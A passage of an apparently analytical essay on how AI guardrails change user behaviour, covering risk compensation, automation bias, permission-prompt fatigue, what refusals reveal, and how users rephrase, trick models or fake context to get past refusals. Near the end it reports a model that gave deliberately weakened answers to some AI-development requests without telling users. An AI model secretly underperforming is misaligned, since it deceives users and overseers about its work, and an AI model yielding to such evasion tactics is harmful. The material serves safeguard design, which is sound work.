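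The effect was larger in a second experiment with 1,568 people, where three-quarters of the false headlines had a red "FALSE" stamp. Participants would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8% of false headlines when none were stamped.

The stamps still did more good than harm, since sharing of false headlines fell to about 21% overall. The extra trust was also reasonable on average, because 16 of the 20 headlines without a stamp were true, compared with half of all headlines in the control group. Similarly, the requests that a guardrail approves should be safer on average than requests in general, but extra trust is dangerous when the guardrail has missed a harmful one.

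Later studies of labels on AI-generated images give mixed support. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that, in two survey experiments with 11,044 people, labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, reports a small effect of this kind among 877 German Instagram users. Unlabelled images seemed more authentic by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the size of the labels' direct effect. The increase was clear only for genuine photographs, which deserved the extra trust, but the study was too small to establish whether the effect was limited to them. A follow-up experiment in *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of the effect.

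These studies are only analogies for AI guardrails. Their participants saw labelled and unlabelled items in one series, but many users of an AI model rarely see a refusal, so they have less reason to infer anything from getting an answer. The effect on AI users may therefore be even smaller.

### The dispute over safer cars

Risk compensation became a prominent idea through an argument about car safety rules. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman examined American rules that required seat belts and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths, because other changes, including drivers' responses, had offset the benefit. Some of the data suggested fewer deaths among car occupants but more among pedestrians, as one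 would expect if protected drivers drove less carefully.

Later research mostly found much less compensation. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav published a study of state seat belt laws. They found that the laws reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence of more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which should have risen if belts had made drivers careless. In 2019, Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of bicycle helmets and risky behaviour. Eighteen gave no support to risk compensation, and the only two that clearly supported it came from the same laboratory.

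Peltzman's claim that changes in behaviour cancel the whole benefit therefore looks wrong as a general rule, but people may compensate for some safety measures and not others. In *Risky Business* (2000), the traffic safety researcher James Hedlund proposed four conditions for such compensation, which can be applied to guardrails.

People must know about a protection before they can respond to it. A user who has never had a request refused may not know that a guardrail exists, while someone who approves an agent's actions one by one sees the safeguard with every approval.

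People must also believe that a safety measure protects them before it can make them careless. A filter against biological weapons protects other people, so a student who gets an answer about cell biology has no reason to feel safer. A check on medical advice, or on an agent that manages the user's own files, protects the user, so an approval could make the user less careful.

People also need a reason to take more risk. Drivers can save time by driving faster, and an engineer with a deadline can save time by not reading code. A person who asks an idle question about chemistry gains little from being bolder.

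The last condition is control, or how much freedom people have to change what they do. Once the model has supplied the exploit code, the engineer can use it however they like. But if an agent works in a closed test environment, its user can do little damage by approving actions carelessly.

These conditions suggest that compensation is most likely when people use agents for their own work, under time pressure and with access to real accounts, and least likely when a silent filter protects strangers. Misuse is a partial exception, because a criminal who learns that a guardrail approves one kind of request has a motive to send more of them, whether or not the approval feels like protection.

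An AI agent might also take more risks after an approval. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models for 30 human biases, including risk compensation, using invented management decisions. They found each bias in at least some models. The test involved no guardrails and used models far weaker than the agents of 2026, so it only shows that the possibility is worth testing.

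### Do people check less?

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a randomised experiment on how people review AI suggestions. Each of 2,784 participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure beside it, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures but presented them as the work of an AI. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

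Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors than the others, which suggests that people accept an answer more readily when disagreeing takes work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. In a guardrail, the extra missed errors could outweigh this gain, because missing a dangerous answer usually does much more harm than checking a safe one twice.

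The type of error mattered more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. An approved answer with an obvious mistake may therefore do little harm, but most users are likely to miss a mistake that only an expert could spot.

People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect. Neither did the quality of the first three suggestions, so seeing three correct ones did not make people careless, although three may be too few to build trust. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so Beck and colleagues could not measure how much people would have checked without them. The suggestions were also answers to a question, whereas a guardrail judges whether an answer is safe.

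People who know the subject seem less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others used paid online workers who had no stake in the result. This suggests that the engineer would check the exploit code more carefully than a typical study participant would, but someone who asks about an unfamiliar medicine might not be as careful.

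### Who feels responsible?

Evidence on responsibility comes mainly from research on sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when those actions involved deception or illegality.

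The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a model that tended to take their side or one that did not. Those with the agreeable model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts. People also trusted the agreeable model more and were keener to use it again.

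A sycophantic reply praises the user, while a guardrail's approval may only let an answer through, so this too is an analogy. The participants also came to feel that they had done little wrong, which differs from feeling that the AI is to blame. In an experiment that varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had replied, the source made no significant difference, but the effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as more objective. That result is relevant to guardrails because users may well see a safety check as objective. If the guardrail approves a bad plan and the model then praises it, the user gets two endorsements, and the praise may be much more persuasive than the approval.

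### People who approve an agent's actions

Studies of AI agents come closest to testing guardrails, because agents often ask a person for permission before they act. The person then serves as a guardrail alongside any automated check.

Many people do a poor job of reviewing agents' permission requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 had chosen "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. The paper warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Human review contributed to 105 of them, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

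In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each decide whether to approve 12 actions by an agent, half of which broke a rule the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a harmless-looking file that contains the raw invoices. People who saw an ordinary permission prompt approved 55.0% of the forbidden actions. The figure was 32.5% with the user's rule and a full history of the agent's steps, and 24.2% with a summary of what the action would do. The difference between the history and the summary could be due to chance.

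No participant saw a safety verdict, so the experiment tests human checking but not the effect of an automated approval. It still shows how much harm can get through a system that relies on a person to catch what the software misses.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest test of how people behave when another safeguard is in place. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action individually. A second group had a model review the actions automatically. A third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money and deleting things.

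Having people write rules gave the weakest protection, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. The rules themselves were rarely the direct cause, because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

This looks like risk compensation, because people who had set up a safeguard then approved more of what it passed to them. Fatigue is a less obvious explanation, since this group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. But Yan compared three designs that differed in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feeling safer. A cleaner test would be to show everyone the same actions and tell a randomly chosen half that an automated check had approved them.

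### When a guardrail makes things worse

Suppose that without a guardrail, 1,000 attempts lead to 10 cases of harm, a rate of 1%. Screening cuts the rate to 0.4%, which leaves 4 cases. If users feel safer and make twice as many attempts, there are 8 cases. If they also check less, and this multiplies the harm per attempt by 1.5, there are 12 cases, more than the 10 without the guardrail.

More generally, let s be the share of harm that screening would prevent if nobody changed their behaviour. Let k be the factor by which the number of attempts grows, and m the factor by which bolder or less careful behaviour multiplies the harm per attempt. The guardrail increases total harm if

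k × m × (1 − s) > 1

| Harm prevented if behaviour stays the same (s) | Value of k × m at which the benefit disappears |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 60% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

The more harm a guardrail prevents, the larger the change in behaviour needed to undo its benefit is therefore likely to be. In the second headline experiment of Pennycook and colleagues, people were about 1.2 times as willing to share a false headline that had not been stamped. If approvals had an effect of that size on harm and the number of attempts stayed the same, the guardrail would increase total harm only if it would otherwise have prevented less than about 18% of it. The comparison is loose, because sharing a headline is not harm, but it suggests that a guardrail would increase total harm only under unusual conditions.

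A partial loss of the guardrail's benefit is more plausible. If attempts rise by 20% and the harm per attempt by 10%, a guardrail that would otherwise have prevented 60% of harm prevents about 47%. Developers who measured its accuracy on a fixed set of requests would overstate its benefit.

h_A includes any loss of care after an approval, but not the harm from extra attempts, which arrive as new requests with their own estimates. Total harm could therefore rise even if every estimate were correct and below the threshold, as can also happen when many small approvals add up.

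Total harm can rise without leaving people worse off. In the example, each attempt carries a 0.6% risk instead of 1%, and users complete about twice as much work. The extra harm may be worth accepting if the attempts are useful and the people harmed are those who choose to make them. It is much harder to justify when others are harmed, like the pedestrians in Peltzman's account.

### What could help?

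One remedy is to show users what the guardrail checked. In the headline study, adding a "TRUE" stamp to most of the true headlines removed the implied truth effect, because readers could then see that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines. Likewise, the user with the wiring plan could see a notice that the guardrail had screened the request for weapons and hacking but not for electrical safety.

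This would correct a mistaken belief about the guardrail's scope, but it would not help when the guardrail checks for the right danger and misses it. The researchers put "TRUE" stamps only on true headlines. A wrong approval that is stamped might be more persuasive than a silent one. A precise statement of the scope could also show attackers where the gaps are, and many users would not read it.

Developers could also show users how uncertain the guardrail is. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software classifies an action as allowed, forbidden or unknown, so it does not treat missing evidence as a sign of safety. But it caught only 89.2% of forbidden actions in a separate test. Reporting "unknown" helps when the software lacks a record it needs, but it does not warn users about a forbidden action that the software classifies as allowed.

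Users may also ignore such information. *Safety Nudges* (2026) studied short notices about possible problems in an AI model's replies, such as invented facts or overconfidence. Participants rated the notices about overconfidence helpful 80% of the time and reported checking doubtful claims more often. But direct scrutiny of the replies did not rise significantly, and in most conversations participants continued without explicitly responding to the notice.

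Asking for the user's judgement before showing the verdict targets automation bias more directly. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one in which people made their own decision before seeing the AI's. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, although participants disliked the most effective ones. Asking first may also preserve users' sense of responsibility, because they commit to a view before seeing the system's verdict.

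In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the summary roughly doubled the time a typical decision took, from 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt to 33 seconds. Over 200 prompts, the extra time is almost an hour, and people who face hundreds of prompts tend to switch them off. Asking more often is not enough either, since Yan's participants approved most of the unwanted actions themselves. Developers should save the summary for actions that are hard to reverse, and ask a specific question, such as what the attached file contains and who will receive it. For routine requests, a short statement of what the guardrail checked takes less time and is less likely to make users turn the safeguard off.

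## Do refusals and warnings steer people away from hazards or point to them?

A refusal withholds an answer but still gives the user information. The user may conclude that an idea is dangerous and drop it, or that it works and pursue it elsewhere, so h_R depends partly on which reaction is more common.

### What a refusal gives away

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "information hazard", defines it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The information may be detailed data or only a general idea that a capable person could develop alone. Drawing attention to a potent way of doing harm can also be a hazard, even if the details are already public, because it saves people who want to do harm from searching through countless options. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard.

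Trying to hide an idea can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. Bostrom's example of a ban that backfired is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to suppress it. The paper lists such hazards but doesn't estimate how common they are.

A refusal can create an attention hazard by confirming that a line of enquiry matters. Bayes' rule shows how strong this confirmation is. Suppose a user thinks there is a 5% chance that an idea is truly hazardous, and knows that the guardrail refuses 90% of hazardous requests and 10% of harmless ones. After a refusal, the probability becomes:

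P(hazardous | refusal) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.32

If the guardrail refuses 50% of harmless requests instead, a refusal raises the probability only to about 9%.

Someone with a thousand such ideas, 50 of them hazardous, could use the first guardrail as a filter. It refuses 140 ideas, including 45 of the hazardous ones. The person would have to investigate about 20 of the original ideas to find one hazard, but only about three of the refused ones. With the guardrail that refuses half of all harmless requests, they would have to investigate about 12 refused ideas.

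| Hazardous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Probability that a refused idea is hazardous | Harmless refusals per thousand requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 84% | About 10 |
| 90% | 10% | 32% | 95 |
| 90% | 50% | 9% | 475 |
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 950 |

As a guardrail becomes more accurate, its refusals become stronger evidence of danger. Developers want to refuse fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic's retrained biology classifier did so. If a guardrail does this while still catching as many real hazards, a larger share of the requests it refuses are dangerous.

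This reasoning assumes that the guardrail can distinguish between ideas that look alike to the user. A filter that blocks every request on a topic reveals only the topic, which the user already knew. An expert who is 90% sure that an idea is hazardous also learns little, because a refusal from the 90%/10% guardrail raises their confidence only to about 99%. The problem is more serious for the harm estimators that Bengio and colleagues propose than for topic filters, because a good estimator might detect a danger that the user had missed.

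Even an informative refusal usually prevents harm, because it withholds help. Suppose 20% of approvals for a hazardous request end in harm (h_A = 20%), while 10% of users persist after a refusal and a fifth of those succeed (h_R = 2%). If the refusal convinces users that the idea is promising and three times as many persist, h_R rises to 6%, still far below 20%. The signal matters more when users need little help. If an ordinary answer would have left them unaware of the idea's potential, a refusal could cause more harm than the answer, as in the earlier case where h_A is 6% and h_R is 14%.

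Outsiders can already learn what companies' systems restrict by tracking their models' refusals. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 topics. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across models, and the researchers detected changes that no company had announced. In August 2025, for example, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more content related to Israel. These refusals were poor evidence of what was dangerous, however, because the text was already public.

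### Do warnings make things more attractive?

A user might also find something more appealing because it is off limits. Psychologists call this the forbidden fruit effect and often explain it by reactance, an unpleasant state that motivates people to restore a threatened freedom. The opposite is the tainted fruit effect, in which a warning makes something less appealing.

Bushman (1998), in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, tested both ideas by offering 360 students three kinds of cream cheese. One group saw labels giving the share of calories from fat, another saw the same labels plus a US Surgeon General's warning about heart disease, and a third saw no labels. Students who saw the warning wanted the full-fat cheese 0.18 standard deviations more than those who saw only the fat content, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

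Bushman interpreted this as reactance. But the warned students did not want the full-fat cheese more than students who saw no label, so the warning did not clearly increase its appeal. They also chose lower-fat cheese than the unlabelled group, by 0.24 standard deviations, and the plain information label had about the same effect. Bushman suggests that warnings may influence behaviour most when people have an easy and reasonably satisfactory alternative, as these students did.

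Studies of films, games and music have often found that restrictive labels increase appeal. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, cite an earlier meta-analysis with an average effect size of 0.25 among male participants and almost zero among female ones. They object that many experiments paired brief product descriptions with unusually prominent labels, such as bold capitals between asterisks. In their own experiment, 657 pupils rated realistic DVD and game covers bearing the age and content symbols used in the Netherlands. The symbols did not make the products more attractive.

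This is good evidence about small symbols on a colourful cover, but a refusal is much harder to overlook because it is the main response to the user's question. In that respect, it is more like the exaggerated labels. The pupils also rated only how attractive the products were, so the experiment does not show what they would have done to get one.

Research on content warnings, which tell people that material may distress them, has measured whether the warnings lead people to avoid it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined 12 studies. In the five that measured avoidance, people viewed the material at about the same rate with or without a warning, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*. Life in Mind's summary of the 2022 draft gives an effect on avoidance of 0.06 standard deviations, with a confidence interval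 from −0.09 to 0.21. Warnings increased distress before viewing by 0.43 standard deviations.

People seem to expect warnings to deter them more often than they do. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material. But Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week, reports that nearly 90% of those who saw a warning still chose to view the content, giving curiosity as the reason. The diary study does not show that warnings attract people, because it does not establish how many would have looked without one.

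The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings* notes that most of the studies in the meta-analysis lasted a single session and took place in Western countries. The studies also concerned distress at seeing something, whereas a guardrail usually warns about what may happen if the user acts on an answer. The cream cheese experiment suggests that a warning about the consequences of an action can have some effect. Even so, until developers have tested a warning on users, the best guess is that it does not make the answer much safer and that the risk remains close to h_A.

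### When access suddenly disappears

A refusal removes access, so it may be closer to censorship than to a label. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) studied what happened when China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. They counted users whose posts carried a location in mainland China, where people could now reach the site only through tools such as a virtual private network (VPN).

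The sample's daily average of such users fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% continued. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China. Once people had a VPN, they could also reach sites that China had blocked for years. New users joined Twitter and Facebook, read blocked political pages on Wikipedia and followed activists, although many had shown no interest in politics before.

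Hobbs and Roberts distinguish this "gateway effect" from the "Streisand effect", in which censorship makes people more interested in the censored material. The block attracted no new users to Instagram. Existing users wanted to keep using it, and the tool they used to get around the block also gave them access to everything else that was censored.

For guardrails, this suggests that mistaken refusals could do harm even if nobody infers anything from them. An engineer who switches to an unfiltered model because of one needless refusal can use it for every later request, including ones a guardrail should refuse. The comparison fits best when a company suddenly restricts something people use regularly, such as help with security testing, and less well when someone asks an idle question, because they have no habit to keep up.

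*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports a field experiment in China in which free access to an uncensored internet did not by itself lead people to seek out politically sensitive information, but temporary encouragement produced a lasting increase. Unlike these participants, a refused user has already asked for the information. Still, the effort of looking elsewhere may stop a user who was only mildly curious, while a refusal that confirms the importance of what they asked about could encourage them to keep looking.

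### Referrals meant to defeat their own forecast

When a classifier detects that someone may be in danger, the system refers them to crisis help, which is meant to prevent the harm the classifier predicted. Two randomised trials tested ways of making people more likely to use that help.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports a trial on Koko, an app where users support one another anonymously. Classifiers flagged 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators handling uncertain cases. The app gave all of them a list of crisis services, then asked a randomly chosen half how likely they were to use one. Those who were not very likely to do so could choose a reason and read a short reply. For example, people who feared that a call would bring the police learned that this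 happens in under 1% of cases.

Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the services. Among people who answered a follow-up, typically about 11 hours later, the extra messages were associated with a 23% increase in reported use. But 59% did not answer, and they were slightly more likely to have been at high risk.

A later Dutch trial did not find the same effect on behaviour. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) randomised 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of contacting a helpline. Half received a message tailored to their reason for not calling, and half received general advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those given the tailored message and 35.7% of those given general advice clicked the link to the helpline, a difference that chance could explain. The tailored message did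 make people rate themselves as more likely to call later.

The Dutch result is stronger evidence about immediate behaviour because it is based on recorded clicks instead of people's memory. However, a click doesn't show that the person talked to anyone, and some people may have called later. Both trials gave everyone some form of referral, so they tested whether a better message helps, not whether detection and referral help at all. Neither trial shows that the intervention reduced harm, so a developer who lowers h_R because the refusal includes a helpline number is assuming an effect that these trials did not measure.

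### The wording of refusals

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how current models phrase refusals. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and used another model to classify the 3,200 responses. The models declined in 77% of cases. In 70% of these refusals, the stated reason was that the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. The stated reason was the system's rules in 6% and a lack of ability in 1%, and the remaining 23% included no reason.

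More than 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 included an apology, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Refusals about suicide and self-harm used the most caring language, but about 40% of them also contained moral criticism of the request. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Some refusals of violent requests suggested that the user might need mental health support. Li and colleagues argue that this can also feel like an accusation and provoke the user to contest the refusal.

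They did not test users' reactions, so they don't show whether accusatory wording causes reactance. They cite user studies in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that explained or redirected. Those studies measured people's opinions of the replies, but a user who likes a refusal may still pursue the request elsewhere. The cream cheese experiment compares plain information with a warning but gives only weak support for reactance.

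The wording of a refusal also changes what a user can infer from it. Suppose the guardrail that refuses 90% of hazardous and 10% of harmless requests adds "this could cause serious harm" to 80% of its correct refusals and 20% of its mistaken ones. A refusal with the warning raises the probability of a real hazard from 5% to about 65%, while one without it raises the probability only to about 11%. Giving a moral reason for a refusal may therefore confirm to a malicious user that the idea is important, and it may also offend a legitimate user.

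### What should a refusal reveal?

Uniform wording would remove this extra clue. If every refusal used the same sentence, the probability would be 32% each time, because the user would still know that the guardrail had refused. But legitimate users wouldn't be able to tell whether to rephrase the request, apply for vetted access or give up. Uniform wording would also serve people in crisis poorly, because they need a different response from someone asking for exploit code.

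If the guardrail refuses every request in a category, a refused idea is no more likely to be hazardous than any other in the category, and the probability stays at 5%. But this blocks 950 harmless requests per thousand, compared with 95 for the 90%/10% guardrail. Vetted access can spare professionals some of these refusals, but not students or hobbyists who can't prove a need. Users can also see where the category's boundary lies, so they still learn which fields the company considers dangerous.

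A partial answer can address a legitimate user's underlying need while withholding the dangerous details. OpenAI's "safe completions", introduced in 2025, take this approach. Li and colleagues found that 39% of refusals in their sample included some substantive alternative. A partial answer also gives the user an easy alternative, and Bushman expects warnings to work best when there is one. An engineer who asks for exploit code might instead learn how to find and patch the flaw, which is enough for many purposes but not for convincing a manager who wants a demonstration.

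Partial answers hide the signal only if the model gives a similar level of detail across related requests. If it answers most questions fully but is vague about one, a careful user can notice the gap. An undisclosed omission may also lead honest users to act on an incomplete answer as if it were complete. Telling them something is missing avoids this but restores the signal.

Explaining a refusal helps most when the guardrail has blocked someone by mistake. The explanation can reveal little if it gives only the category and the next step. "This falls under our cybersecurity restrictions, and you can apply for access here" gives an engineer a way forward without ranking one technique above another, whereas "This technique would make the attack much more effective" would show a criminal which technique to pursue. Guardrails should give the first kind of explanation by default, because most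 users already know what topic they asked about. For the few requests where the guardrail may detect a danger that the user has not noticed, developers have a stronger reason to refuse the surrounding category as well, even though more legitimate users will lose access.

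## How do users adapt to refusals?

After a refusal, a user can give up, add honest context, reword the request, go to another source, or lie about their purpose. The security engineer who asked for exploit code might explain that they are testing their own company's server, or ask how to detect the flaw instead. A criminal might claim to be a security engineer. Either might try another company's model. Each response has its own chance of leading to harm, and h_R is the average of those chances, weighted by how often users respond in each way.

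### What chat logs show

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how often a refusal ends a conversation. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse one user's request and answer an almost identical one from another. Kireyev compared such users in two public collections of real chats with 15 models, which gave 13 reasonably precise estimates, each for one model and one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal cut the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

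A raw comparison of refused users with everyone else would have exaggerated the effect of refusals, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early even when they get an answer. With one model, Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the gap shrank to about 3 points after Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked.

Most users who stayed kept pursuing the same request. Kireyev had a language model classify 2,651 messages that users sent after a refusal:

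- 58% repeated or rephrased the request.
- 20% tried to trick or pressure the model, compared with 6.5% of messages after an answer.
- 10% moved to a new topic.
- 8% complained.

These categories don't separate users who added true context from users who only changed the wording, so the logs don't show how common honest clarification is.

Some of this behaviour isn't a reaction to a particular refusal. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, studied 275,635 story requests in WildChat, one of the collections that Kireyev used. Among sensitive requests, 17% of those that followed a refusal repeated the earlier text within two hours, but so did 8% of those that followed an answer. When a series of related requests included an attempt to evade the safeguards, the first attempt came in the opening message 83% of the time. Those users had apparently adapted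 to how they expected the guardrail to behave before it refused anything in that series.

Deshmukh and colleagues also found that 94% of revised story requests built on a request from a different conversation, so some users who seem to leave in Kireyev's data may have continued in a new chat. Both collections come from research services whose users are often enthusiasts and testers, and most of the models are old by 2026 standards.

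User studies suggest why people might look elsewhere. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate an AI system's replies to 18 questions. Participants liked correct answers best, then false answers, then refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. These refusals cited a lack of knowledge rather than safety. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) studied safety refusals with about 480 people and found that flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial answers the least negative. Neither result shows what people would do next, but a refused user may well settle for a less reliable source that answers.

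### The game of strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard theory of how people adapt to a classifier. It begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

They model the problem as a game with two players. The Jury publishes a classifier, and the Contestant, who knows how it works, can change what they present at some cost. A Contestant with true features x presents whichever features x′ give the highest value of:

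f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is +1 if the classifier accepts and −1 if it rejects, and c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a Contestant who would be rejected makes a change only if it leads to acceptance and costs less than 2. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, so it has to anticipate these changes.

Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with more than 100 books, and every family would pay up to the price of 50 books for admission. If the cut-off is 101, a family with 60 books will buy 41 more. The school can prevent this by setting the cut-off at 150, because only families that already have more than 100 books will then buy the rest. But a family with 110 books, whose child the school already wanted, now has to buy 40 books it doesn't need. A stricter guardrail can similarly make the engineer do extra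 work to get a harmless request approved.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to design a nearly optimal classifier when costs are "separable". This roughly means that each set of features can be assigned a number, and the cost of changing from one set to another is the difference between their numbers, as with the books. For general cost functions, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a local optimum, a classifier that small changes cannot improve, is computationally hard. These are worst-case results, but they give developers little reason to expect an exact solution for something as varied as written requests.

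The theory suggests that a guardrail should rely on evidence that users can't easily change without giving up their aim. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily change some features of a message, but removing a link to malware defeats its purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and their estimates of how hard features are to change were wrong. Similarly, a criminal who wants exploit code can easily change the stated reason for the request, but can't stop asking for working code without giving up the aim.

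### Honest context and false claims

Some changes make a person a better candidate, but the original game treats every change as gaming. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) gives the example of a student applying to college. Studying harder improves the student's ability, while moving to a school where it is easier to rank highly improves only the application.

A refused user can change the estimate, the risk or both. In the exploit example, the estimate h_A = 0.30 is the average of the risks for criminals (0.50) and engineers (0.10), who are equally numerous. If an engineer proves who they are, the estimate falls to 0.10 because the guardrail has more information, but the request is no safer than before. If the engineer then asks for code that works only on a test copy, the risk itself might fall to 0.03. A criminal who falsely claims to be an engineer also lowers the estimate,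 but the risk stays at 0.50.

A guardrail with a threshold of 0.10 would still refuse the verified engineer's original request and approve the safer one. This is a good outcome, but a guardrail that treated every reworded request as an attack would prevent it.

Anyone can claim to be testing their own systems. Suppose 90% of engineers and 30% of criminals do. Someone who makes the claim then has a 75% chance of being an engineer, and h_A falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Once criminals notice that the claim helps, more of them will make it. If they make it as often as engineers do, it carries no information and the estimate should return to 0.30. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous biology tasks look like ordinary research, but doesn't say how many such attempts there have been.

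Identity checks make it harder for users to lie about who they are. OpenAI began a programme for vetted security professionals in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) and later announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*). Its classifiers refuse approved members less often, though OpenAI keeps some safeguards and forbids members to resell access or share it with outsiders. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. There appear to be no published figures on how often such programmes admit a malicious applicant or turn away an honest one, so it is hard to say how much an approval should lower h_A.

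A company can also charge for repeated attempts. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic bills for some requests that its classifiers block before the model answers, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. These requests involve biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, or the development of advanced AI models, where the company says its false positive rates are lowest. It doesn't charge for requests blocked at that stage in other categories, such as cybersecurity. The limit makes sense because honest users whom the classifier blocks by mistake would also pay to retry.

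### Where the theory fits guardrails badly

Users rarely know a guardrail's rules, unlike the Contestant, who knows the classifier exactly. Companies usually publish only broad categories, and Dai and colleagues detected changes in refusals that no company had announced. Users also don't choose the best response, contrary to the theory's assumption, and many send the same text again after a refusal.

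Anthropic's Fable 5, launched in June 2026, gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI and did not tell users, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, the blogger Willison (2026) quotes the company's apology and its promise to make the restriction visible.

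Hiding a verdict gives attackers less to adapt to, but it also stops honest users from adding context or finding a better source, so they may rely on a poor answer. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust defence, because information about a classifier leaks and outsiders can often infer how it works from its results.

The most important difference is that the Contestant cannot leave the game. The Jury succeeds when it correctly rejects someone, but a guardrail can correctly identify a criminal, refuse, and still prevent no harm because the criminal gets the same code from another model.

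### How displacement determines h_R

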